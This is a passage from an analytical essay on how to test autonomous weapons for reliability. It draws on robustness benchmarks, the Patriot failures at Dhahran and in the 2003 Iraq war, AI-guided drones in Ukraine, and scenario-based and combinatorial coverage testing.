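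Jamming can delay or block commands and deprive a machine of information about its own position. The nearest comparison here is a simulation of robot arms. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot-control models on 40 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, in 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent. On average, the models kept 70 percent of their normal success rate when some commands were lost, 48 percent when commands arrived late, and 33 percent when something blocked part of the camera's view. When the robot lost all information about its own position and posture, three models failed almost completely, while the other four did barely worse than at milder levels of the same disturbance. Two models that each succeeded 95 percent of the time in normal conditions differed by almost eight percentage points under disturbance, so normal tests would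 not have shown which was sturdier.

### Whether larger models cope better

One reply is that these failures come from narrowly trained software. A model that has learned from billions of varied images should recognize a launcher under netting because it has seen other things under netting. Such a model might prevent whole classes of surprises at once, which is necessary by Koopman's arithmetic.

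The TNO experiment offers some support for this. Stein and colleagues used a general image-editing model to add camouflage to their ordinary training photographs, then retrained the detector on a mixture of the original and edited images. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, although it had never trained on a real camouflaged vehicle, because the editing model could already depict leaves and nets well enough to help.

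But for multispectral camouflage, which is rare in public photographs, the score went from 75.4 to 70.9, a change within the variation between training runs. Adapting the editor with 14 real examples brought the score to 76.5, or 79.8 with more synthetic images. General knowledge helped more with disguises that resemble ordinary things than with one that only armies use. Stein and colleagues also had to know which disguise to ask for. The detector had learned from several large collections of general images before they trained it on military vehicles, and camouflage still lowered its score by 30 points.

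In the German experiments, the size of the model affected the score much less than the training data did. A model with 14 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) raised the score from 65.7 to 74.7 and cut false detections from 8 to 3 percent, but it still missed 54 percent of the drones, the same share as the small model. Changing the training data moved the score between 13.1 and 74.7. Lenhard and colleagues also found that adding examples of a difficult setting was not always enough. Scenes with buildings made up 43 percent of the training images, yet the detector missed 64 percent of the drones in such scenes.

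The robot models that Chen and colleagues tested are general systems that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models that did best and worst in normal conditions also did best and worst under disturbance, so better models do seem to cope better. But every model lost at least 34 percentage points. An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), found such models most vulnerable to a changed camera angle or starting position. Models with an extra camera on the robot's wrist did better, which suggests that adding a sensor can sometimes help more than using a larger model.

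None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a cheap drone with its link cut can't use a model in a data center, only what fits on board. Better generalization would also reduce the failure rate in new conditions, but a commander still wouldn't know what that rate was. If a model is widely available, the enemy can also get a copy and test disguises against it.

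### Recognizing the unfamiliar

The drone would not need to handle every surprise if it could detect one and break off the attack. Koopman considers detecting surprises far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

Novelty is especially hard to detect when familiar things have also changed their appearance. The software should accept a launcher in odd light but reject a caged tractor. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test in which the familiar objects appeared in altered forms and the novel ones were of other types. One measure was the chance that a method rates a random novel image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Earlier methods scored 50 to 69 percent, and the best new one scored 80. The other measure was the false-positive rate, which by the field's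 usual convention is the share of novel images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones. It was 79 to 98 percent for the earlier methods and 56 percent for the best new one.

If the drone's software did as well as that best method, it would catch 44 percent of the caged tractors, and wrong attacks would fall from 1 percent of missions to 0.56 percent. The drone would also break off from 5 percent of the launchers it should attack. Many commanders would accept that trade, but the drone would still attack 56 percent of the caged tractors.

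Developers also can't rely on a published ranking to pick the best method. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best one depends on the kind of images involved. One method, for example, did well when the familiar images formed compact groups and poorly when they were very varied. Most methods only classify whole pictures, but the drone has to find objects within a scene. Very few methods exist for that, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera.

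Testers can measure how well a novelty detector works only on novelties they have thought of, so its error rate is uncertain for the same reason as the drone's. An enemy can also exploit a detector that works. If the drone breaks off its attack whenever a vehicle looks strange, launcher crews have an incentive to alter their vehicles' appearance.

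## Failures that combat revealed

Combat has exposed weapons to conditions that their tests missed, and investigators have traced a few of the resulting failures in detail. The best documented involve the Patriot, a US Army air-defense system. Its radar and computer track incoming aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors toward them, either automatically or under manual control. Unlike the commander's drone, the Patriot is supervised by a crew, but in both wars described here the crews depended on its software's interpretation of the radar signals.

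### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base there, but it never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

Once the radar has detected a missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next, and the radar processes signals only from the range gate, an area around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds in registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about one part in a million. The error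 grew for as long as the computer stayed on.

| Hours since the computer was switched on | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, the system could not track a Scud because the missile would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

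Engineers had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection. After four hours, the range gate would have shifted by about 9 meters for a target at that speed. The shift at Dhahran was 75 times as large, because the battery had run 25 times as long and GAO's table assumes a target about three times as fast.

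A thousand four-hour trials without a failure would have supported an estimate of less than one failure per 1,300 hours, but any battery with this software would have lost track of Scuds after 20 hours of continuous operation. Testers would have found the fault in a single test if they had left the computer on for a day and then presented it with a simulated Scud. The Army had a facility for such simulations in Huntsville, Alabama, and ran an endurance test after the war.

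Crews guarding fixed sites routinely ran the Patriot for long periods, a condition that was novel to its designers. On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift is proportional to running time and the system loses a Scud at 50 percent, which gives the 20-hour limit. Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch.

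They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long that meant. Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive relies on the same two safeguards, monitoring and quick correction.

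The Patriot battery might have missed even with an accurate clock. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher et al., 1999) reviews a long public dispute between the Army and outside scientists over how well the Patriot performed in the war as a whole.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, and the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

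The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes one of the shootdowns. A Tornado jet had just begun its descent toward its base in Kuwait at night when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. US Central Command concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

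The British inquiry found that several failures had combined. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably from a loss of power, and the cockpit instruments might not have shown the failure. A second, unencrypted IFF code could have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practiced on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

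FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the ministry spoke of "unique circumstances". The combination may have been unique, but its parts were familiar, so the condition was rare rather than novel. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF was "not exactly a surprise", since it had shown up in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

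Some of these conditions may have been linked, since the inquiry thought the missing communications equipment might have made it harder for the battery to get the unencrypted codes. If so, multiplying their separate frequencies would understate how often they occur together, as it does for programs that tend to fail together.

No affordable series of randomly chosen flights would have contained this combination. The Board reckoned that 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units gave Patriots millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, enough to make even a very improbable failure likely to happen somewhere. A staged test, however, would have been cheap. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, so testers could have flown an aircraft with its IFF switched off along that route toward a battery, or fed the route into the classification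 software without flying. Either test could have shown that the criteria were too broad, but not whether a tired crew with a minute to decide would fire.

The Board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. That ratio affects how far a crew should trust the label on the screen. Suppose the software recognizes every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, fewer than one warning in 200 would be wrong. Operators who learn to trust the system in exercises with many missiles will therefore trust it too much when almost all the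 traffic is friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

### Guidance under jamming in Ukraine

The US company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements were written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the drone used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022, as Skydio's own team had warned. Jamming was common at the front and well known to engineers, but the requirements did not include it. Testing drones against jamming is practical. In 2024 another US company, Shield AI, flew its V-BAT drone over a Ukrainian range with seven powerful jammers running at once, and then used it at the front to locate an air-defense battery.

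Autonomous terminal guidance is a common way to counter jamming of attack drones. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and selects the target, and software then steers the drone the rest of the way without the radio link. The software can often lock on from a kilometer away, well outside the radius of about 200 to 300 meters that portable Russian jammers protect.

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews rather than mission logs. People from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed they were correct, but some of those companies sell the guidance.

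The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. CSIS's operators said that highly skilled pilots usually succeed on 30 to 50 percent of missions without guidance, so guidance might less than double their success rate. A fair comparison would also count missions from the same point. If the lower figure includes drones lost on the way to the target and the higher one includes only those that got close enough to lock on, part of the gain comes from the difference in counting. "Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which probably means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

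Still, a large improvement is plausible, because the software addresses a known cause of failure and both armies have adopted it. It is less clear how well the software works against difficult targets such as moving vehicles. CSIS describes one Ukrainian system that can engage vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometers per hour and another that can engage them at up to 80, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". These accounts may concern different products or conditions, but nobody can reconcile them without counts of attempts and hits.

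Most of this record concerns reaching a target rather than choosing one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both sides still made only limited use of AI in drones, for narrow tasks such as locking on to a target. Even a well-measured 80 percent success rate for these semi-autonomous drones would therefore give the commander little idea of how often a drone that searches for its own targets would attack a tractor.

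### Drones that choose their own targets

In 2026 Russia began using drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian officials told the *New York Times* that Russia had been testing them in attacks on the city of Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Investigators found cameras and small commercial computers in the wreckage of these Molniya drones, but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

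On July 6 one of the drones killed three people near a gas station in the city. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's operators had sent it toward the station, and software reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks chose the final target. The drone failed to get around a building on the way and exploded nearby. A CSIS researcher called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

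A building beside a gas station is neither rare nor novel, and any test over a mocked-up street would have included one. But outsiders do not know what trials, if any, the drone had passed, so Russia may have been testing it in combat rather than using a weapon that had already passed its tests. The attack would have endangered civilians even without the malfunction, because the drone would have hit propane tanks at a gas station.

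Ukrainian units first shot down some of the Russian drones with interceptor drones in late June, less than two months after Russia's tests began, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). The Russian drones transmit no radio signals, so jamming an operator's link cannot stop them, and Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned on July 3 that conventional drone detectors might miss them. These reports do not give the share of drones that got through before or after the interceptions began.

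Decoys have a similar effect on guidance software. Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and CSIS describes Ukrainian engineers frequently retraining their recognition models on new footage to keep up. In October 2026, LB.ua asked a spokesman for one Ukrainian guidance maker whether decoys could fool AI guidance (*Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*). The rate of 70 to 80 percent dates from early 2025 at the latest, so a commander in late 2026 would be relying on a figure that predates many rounds of adaptation by both sides.

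### From cases to rates

One well-investigated failure can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The failure at Dhahran showed that how well a Patriot tracks can depend on how long it has been running. Calculating a failure rate, however, also requires counting the occasions on which the weapon did not fail, and deciding which occasions to include.

The 2003 war is unusual because the Defense Science Board published figures for this. Dividing the two shootdowns by different totals gives very different rates.

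| Two shootdowns out of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that Patriots engaged (nine missiles, two aircraft) | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Encounters, if every flight met every Patriot unit once | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, calculated the rate per flight. He said that about 99.8 percent of the 15,800 flights flown by mid-April had not been engaged by Patriots. (Two out of 15,800 actually gives 99.99 percent.) Victoria Samson, an analyst at a Washington think tank, objected and saw "a systemic problem". The per-flight figure helps a pilot judge the risk of flying home. A commander deciding whether to let batteries fire automatically should consider the 18 percent as well.

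A rate estimated from two shootdowns also has a wide margin of error. If the shootdowns were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700. The estimate applies only to flights like those in that war, with the same software, routes and faulty IFF.

Investigations also don't show how much each cause contributed. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, but it studied only the flight that was shot down. Other aircraft may have flown past Patriots with a failed IFF and landed safely. Without knowing how many did, nobody can calculate how much a failed IFF raises the risk, or which of the eight factors is most urgent to fix.

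For most weapons, even the reported number of failures is unreliable, because reports reach the public selectively. Suppose a drone unit flies 1,000 missions and hits its target on 200 of them. If it posts videos of 90 percent of the hits and 5 percent of the failures, the public sees 180 hits and 40 failures, so the success rate appears to be 82 percent when it is actually 20 percent. Selective reporting can produce a gap as large as the one CSIS's interviewees attribute to guidance software, although there is no evidence that it did so in their case.

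Selection can also make failures seem more common than they are, because accidents that kill people attract investigators and thousands of uneventful missions do not. The attack in Zaporizhzhia became known because it killed civilians in a city where Ukrainian investigators could collect the wreckage, and because some drones of the same type had failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks have been reported. But Ukrainian investigators cannot inspect those sites, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

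Governments keep secret some of what they know about these failures. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its findings, and the full report is classified. Even the Board, which had access to military briefings, often found too little data to determine exactly what caused the incidents.

Routine recording avoids some of these problems. The first warning about the Patriot's clock came from recorders on Israeli batteries, while those batteries could still track Scuds and before the fault had killed anyone. US commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. A unit that uses one-way drones could send a second drone to film some of the strikes. It would have to choose those strikes at random, before knowing the outcomes, because even a thousand videos selected for looking impressive would not support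 any bound on the rate of wrong attacks. A hundred randomly chosen strikes with no wrong attack would put that rate below about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for the conditions of that period.

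## Scenario tests and measures of coverage

In scenario-based testing, testers describe situations they expect to be difficult, stage them on a range or in a simulator, and score what the system does. One staged flight before the 2003 war, for example, could have exposed the flaw in the Patriot's classification criteria. Testers can find a weakness with far fewer trials this way, but it is harder to estimate a failure rate from the results.

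### From an operating envelope to a list of tests

The civilian model is ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), which covers automated driving on limited-access highways. Developers first set safety test objectives, typically in one of two forms. A frequency limit might require the car's perception software to output a wrongly perceived object less than once in a stated number of hours. A reference model might require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. For the drone, testers could require that it spare every vehicle a trained operator would spare after seeing the same picture. They can check this rule one scenario at a time, but they need a representative sample of operating conditions to check a frequency limit.

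The developers then set the range of each relevant condition, such as the speed of surrounding traffic, within the operating envelope. They look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. A scenario with at least one risk factor counts as critical. For the drone, a low sun or a farm truck as long as a launcher would be a risk factor.

At this stage a scenario may be only a sentence, such as "the drone finds a truck next to a launcher in low sun". *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) describes how engineers make it precise. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, for example a sun 5 to 20 degrees above the horizon and a truck 10 to 100 meters from the launcher. A concrete scenario fixes every value. One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers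 have to choose which to run. They run these in a simulator, on a test track or on a road, and compare the results with the objectives. If the system falls short, its developers revise it and the process starts again.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook sets out a similar sequence for military systems. Test teams break the mission into behaviors, list every relevant input and output, note which factors they can't control, and build a table of tests. The guidebook recommends starting with large, cheap batches of tests on single components, such as the target detector and its camera. Testers then drop the conditions in which the component plainly fails or easily succeeds, and use expensive live trials for the rest. This reduces the number of flights, but the live trials are then a deliberately unrepresentative sample of the missions.

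The guidebook's list of factors shows why testers have to be selective. Weather alone has ten entries, from temperature to sun angle, and terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces add many more. According to the guidebook, the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions to trillions. Just twenty factors give 3.5 billion combinations if each has three values, and 1.1 trillion if each has four.

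### Every pair of conditions in two dozen flights

Suppose the drone's testers choose ten factors, including light, weather, ground, camouflage and nearby vehicles, and four values for each. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 24 flights a day, flying each combination once would take about 120 years.

Combinatorial testing covers every small group of conditions instead of every full combination. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, but four flights are enough to include every pair:

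| Flight | Launcher | Sun | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the open | High | Intact |
| 2 | In the open | Low | Cut |
| 3 | Under netting | High | Cut |
| 4 | Under netting | Low | Intact |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. If the drone fails whenever netting and low sun coincide, flight 4 will reveal it. But no flight combines netting, low sun and a cut link, so the testers would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

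Ten factors form 45 pairs. If each factor has four values, each pair has 16 possible combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each flight covers 45 of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 16 flights. But 16 are not enough, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* puts the smallest possible number at between 21 and 24.

| Groups of conditions | Number of groups | Share that 24 such flights cover |
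|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs | 720 | 100% |
| Triples | 7,680 | At most 37.5% |
| Groups of four | 53,760 | At most 9.4% |
| Full combinations of ten | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

The testers could truthfully report these 24 flights as 100 percent coverage or as 0.002 percent.

Covering every triple of values takes 151 tests, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testers who chose combinations at random would need more than 900. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n, where n is the number of factors, v the number of values for each, and t the number of factors tested together. For pairs, going from ten factors to 20 therefore adds only about 30 percent more tests, while going from four values to eight requires about four times as many.

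A designed experiment repeats each condition often enough to measure its effect. A pairwise test set may include a given pair of conditions only once, so it can trigger a failure but can't measure how often that failure occurs.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Pairwise testing is useful because most software failures need only one or two conditions, as NIST found in research it began in 1999. In a NASA database application, 67 percent of failures needed only a single value to trigger them. Testing all pairs would have exposed 93 percent, and testing all triples 98 percent. For a web server, the corresponding figures were about 40, 70 and almost 90 percent, according to *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a LogiGear Magazine article by NIST researchers and others. It also describes a medical device that failed only when four conditions coincided: the patient had taken an extra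 dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests of all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", within reason and with no guarantee. An earlier NIST page called the data "certainly not conclusive". The sample could also be biased, because engineers can only count the factors in failures they have noticed and explained, and a failure that needed eight factors would be rare and hard to diagnose.

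There is some evidence that testers find more faults with pairwise tests than by hand. In each of ten commercial projects, two teams tested the same application, one with its usual methods and one with a pairwise tool. The pairwise teams found every defect that the others found, and in five projects they found more. But Justin Hunter, who conducted the study, heads a company that sells such a tool.

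It is doubtful that the NIST finding carries over to learned systems. The finding probably arises partly from the way people write programs. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) compares the failure data with 7,685 branch conditions in avionics software, and the number of variables in a condition follows a similar distribution to the number of factors in a fault. If a faulty line runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, the program fails when both conditions are met. An image-recognition network has no such lines. Its output depends on thousands of pixels at once, and factors such as "netting" or "low sun" are only a tester's summary of those pixels.

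A summary like this also makes a single test less informative. One test finds the faulty line because it runs every time its two conditions hold, but a drone might miss a launcher under netting in low sun on only 30 percent of passes, depending on how the net falls. Testers would then need nine passes to have a 95 percent chance of revealing the weakness, and in a set of 24 flights, each pair of conditions comes up only once or twice.

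Testers also have to reduce continuous conditions to a few values, and they may miss a weakness that lies between those values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* notes that testing learned systems also requires reducing continuous conditions in this way.

Even so, some researchers have found combinations useful for testing learned software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes them as well suited to testing object detectors, but recommends adding random tests because a fault may appear only when more factors combine than the test set covers. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. That finding is evidence about choosing training data, and it doesn't show that a model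 tested with high coverage will rarely fail.

The rule is easier to trust for the conventional part of the drone's software, such as the timer that ends the mission and the logic that handles a lost link. The Patriot's clock fault fits the rule, since it depended mainly on one factor, how long the system had been running.

### Measures of coverage

Testers use at least four measures of coverage, and each can reach 100 percent while the others are low.

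| Measure | What 100 percent would mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| Factor combinations | Every listed pair (or triple) of conditions came up at least once |
| Scenario space | At least one test fell into every category of situation and outcome |
| Code | Every line, or every branch, of the program ran at least once |
| Neuron activation | Every unit in the neural network responded strongly to at least one picture |

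Scenario-space measures sort whole test runs into bins. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for simulated driving, uses bins for the operating conditions, the interaction with other road users, the type of risk, the car's behavior, the way it failed and whether the run was valid. It combines two figures:

coverage = α × (single bins filled) + (1 − α) × (pairs of bins filled)

Each figure is a share between 0 and 1. The first is a weighted average over the categories, and the testers choose α. If a set of tests fills every bin but only 60 percent of the pairs, its coverage is 80 percent with α at 0.5 and 96 percent with α at 0.9. Because the bins include types of failure, a car that never failed could score lower than one that failed in many ways. The score can help testers decide which simulations to run next, but it would be a poor basis for comparing two cars.

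Code coverage helps testers find parts of a conventional program that no test has run. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that coverage does not necessarily indicate whether the whole autonomous system has been tested adequately. Coverage is even less informative for a neural network, which typically runs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty field can execute nearly all of its code.

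Researchers devised neuron coverage to fill that gap, but the evidence for it is weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with two measures of how well networks withstand small changes to an image. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with one measure and a weak negative correlation with the other, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.

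Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison of two ways to generate test images. One method searched for images that raised neuron coverage, and the other used the network's gradients (how its output responds to small changes in the input) to search for errors directly. The gradient method was again more effective, but retraining networks with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found. Coverage can therefore help testers find failures that retraining based on another method leaves unfixed, even though a high coverage score doesn't predict reliability.

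None of the four measures can establish when it is safe to stop testing. Zhao and colleagues note that the remaining risk is unknown even when tests reach 100 percent on a measure, because coverage records which conditions were tested, not how often the system will fail. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test automated vehicles. They found that judging whether the evidence was comprehensive enough remained a particular gap. The sample was small, and the researchers or their industry partners already knew seven of the nine.

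### IDA's case against standard designs

Some analysts doubt that any standard test design can cover all the states an autonomous system can be in. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that what such a system does next depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission, and the courses of action it works out for itself, and that there are far too many combinations of these to test. Designed experiments can't guarantee coverage either, because these systems can respond very differently to similar inputs. Statistical sampling also fails, the paper argues, because nobody is likely to know how often each combination will occur, even without an adversary.

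Sparrow and colleagues conclude that counting successful missions won't be enough. Testers should search for problem areas and record the system's internal steps, so they can tell whether it misperceived the scene, reasoned badly about it or chose a poor action. If the drone dives on a tractor, for example, engineers need to know whether its software mistook the tractor for a launcher or recognized it correctly and steered toward the wrong object, because they would fix these faults in different places.

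The argument is persuasive about designed experiments, but the number of states is not in itself an obstacle to sampling. If testers could draw 3,000 missions at random from the true operational profile, and all succeeded, they could claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent whether the profile contained a thousand combinations or a trillion. Pollsters likewise don't need a much larger sample for a larger country. Testers can't do this with weapons because they don't know the profile and the enemy can change it.

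Sparrow and colleagues also exempt simple autonomous functions, such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. They point out that the military already fields explosives whose chance of a catastrophic accident is below one in a million, based on analysis as well as testing. They propose a similar approach for autonomy, in which developers combine all their evidence in a structured argument, or assurance case.

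Seven years later, the guidebook still makes designed experiments one of its main methods, and says that Pentagon regulations require the wider set of statistical techniques that includes them. This is compatible with much of IDA's argument, because a designed experiment can still find large weaknesses.

### From a pass rate to a failure rate

Suppose the drone's testers fly 50 missions in each of four scenarios, and the staff estimate how often each will occur at the front. (The figures are invented.)

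| Scenario | Failures in 50 flights | Failure rate | Share of missions | Contribution to overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, high sun | 1 | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| In the open, low sun | 5 | 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Under netting, high sun | 20 | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Under netting, low sun | 34 | 68% | 1% | 0.7% |
| **All** | **60 of 200** | **30%** | **100%** | **4.0%** |

The drone passed 70 percent of its tests, but it would succeed on about 96 percent of missions. A pass rate depends on the testers' choice of scenarios as well as on the drone. Testers could raise this one to 84 percent by running another 200 tests in the easiest scenario, without changing the drone.

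Zhao and colleagues define the quantity that a user needs as the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario:

pfs = Σ Op(x) × I(x)

Op(x) is the probability of meeting concrete scenario x in use, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. For continuous conditions, the sum becomes an integral. The last column of the table is an estimate of this sum.

The estimate is valid only if the mix of test conditions matches actual use within each scenario as well as between scenarios. If the testers always hung the most confusing net and waited for the lowest sun, as good scenario testers might, then 68 percent overstates the failure rate for that row. The testers also flew only 50 missions in the scenario that makes up 90 percent of use. One failure in 50 flights is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which alone could raise the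 overall rate to about 10 percent. Simulation makes it easier to concentrate on difficult conditions and then correct for their frequency, as a vehicle-testing framework from the University of Michigan does.

Weighting also affects which faults are worth fixing. Eliminating every failure under netting in low sun would cut the overall failure rate from 4.0 to 3.3 percent, while halving the failure rate in the open under a high sun would cut it to 3.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that neither scenario tests nor ordinary mileage always improves safety more. Scenario tests find more faults in difficult conditions, while ordinary use tends to reveal the faults that cause most failures. The case for scenario tests is stronger for weapons than for cars, because an enemy who discovers the weakness under netting will make those conditions occur in much more than 1 percent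 of missions.

### Conditions missing from the list

The 24 flights in the earlier example cover all 720 pairs, but the testers' ten factors don't include what is on a vehicle's roof. When farmers start to weld cages onto their tractors, coverage therefore remains 100 percent. Covering every triple wouldn't change this, because coverage is measured only over the listed factors.

If someone reports the cages, the testers can add an eleventh factor with four values, one of which is a bare roof, bringing the total to 880 pairs. The old flights all involved bare roofs, so they cover 760 of the 880, and coverage falls to 86 percent. That figure still looks respectable, although no flight has included a cage and the drone may attack half the tractors that have one. Nobody could have calculated even that figure before the cages were reported.

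Building the list more systematically can reduce such gaps. METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a statement by Japan's trade ministry, says that the approach Japan proposed for ISO 34502 derives critical scenarios "without omission". The approach classifies what an automated car does as recognizing, judging or operating, and lists the potentially dangerous events under each heading. These lists can still have gaps, even though the three headings may well be complete, since a car that causes a crash has usually failed to see, decide or act correctly. For example, "misidentifies a vehicle" covers the drone's error with the tractor but gives testers no reason to build a cage.

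ISO's own text is more cautious, and says that developers can vary known hazardous scenarios to search for unknown ones, which can reduce the number of unknown scenarios. The scenario analysis also leaves out limits that are specific to one system's design, such as a learned classifier's failure to identify an object correctly. ISO assigns these to separate analyses that start from the system itself. This division makes sense for cars, because regulators can then use one list of scenarios for many manufacturers, but the classifier's failures are the problem that matters most for the commander's drone.

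## Simulation that concentrates on rare failures

Testers can correct for a test's emphasis on difficult conditions more easily in a simulator, because they know exactly how much they have exaggerated each difficulty. They can also run thousands of missions without destroying a drone.

### The cost of waiting for failures

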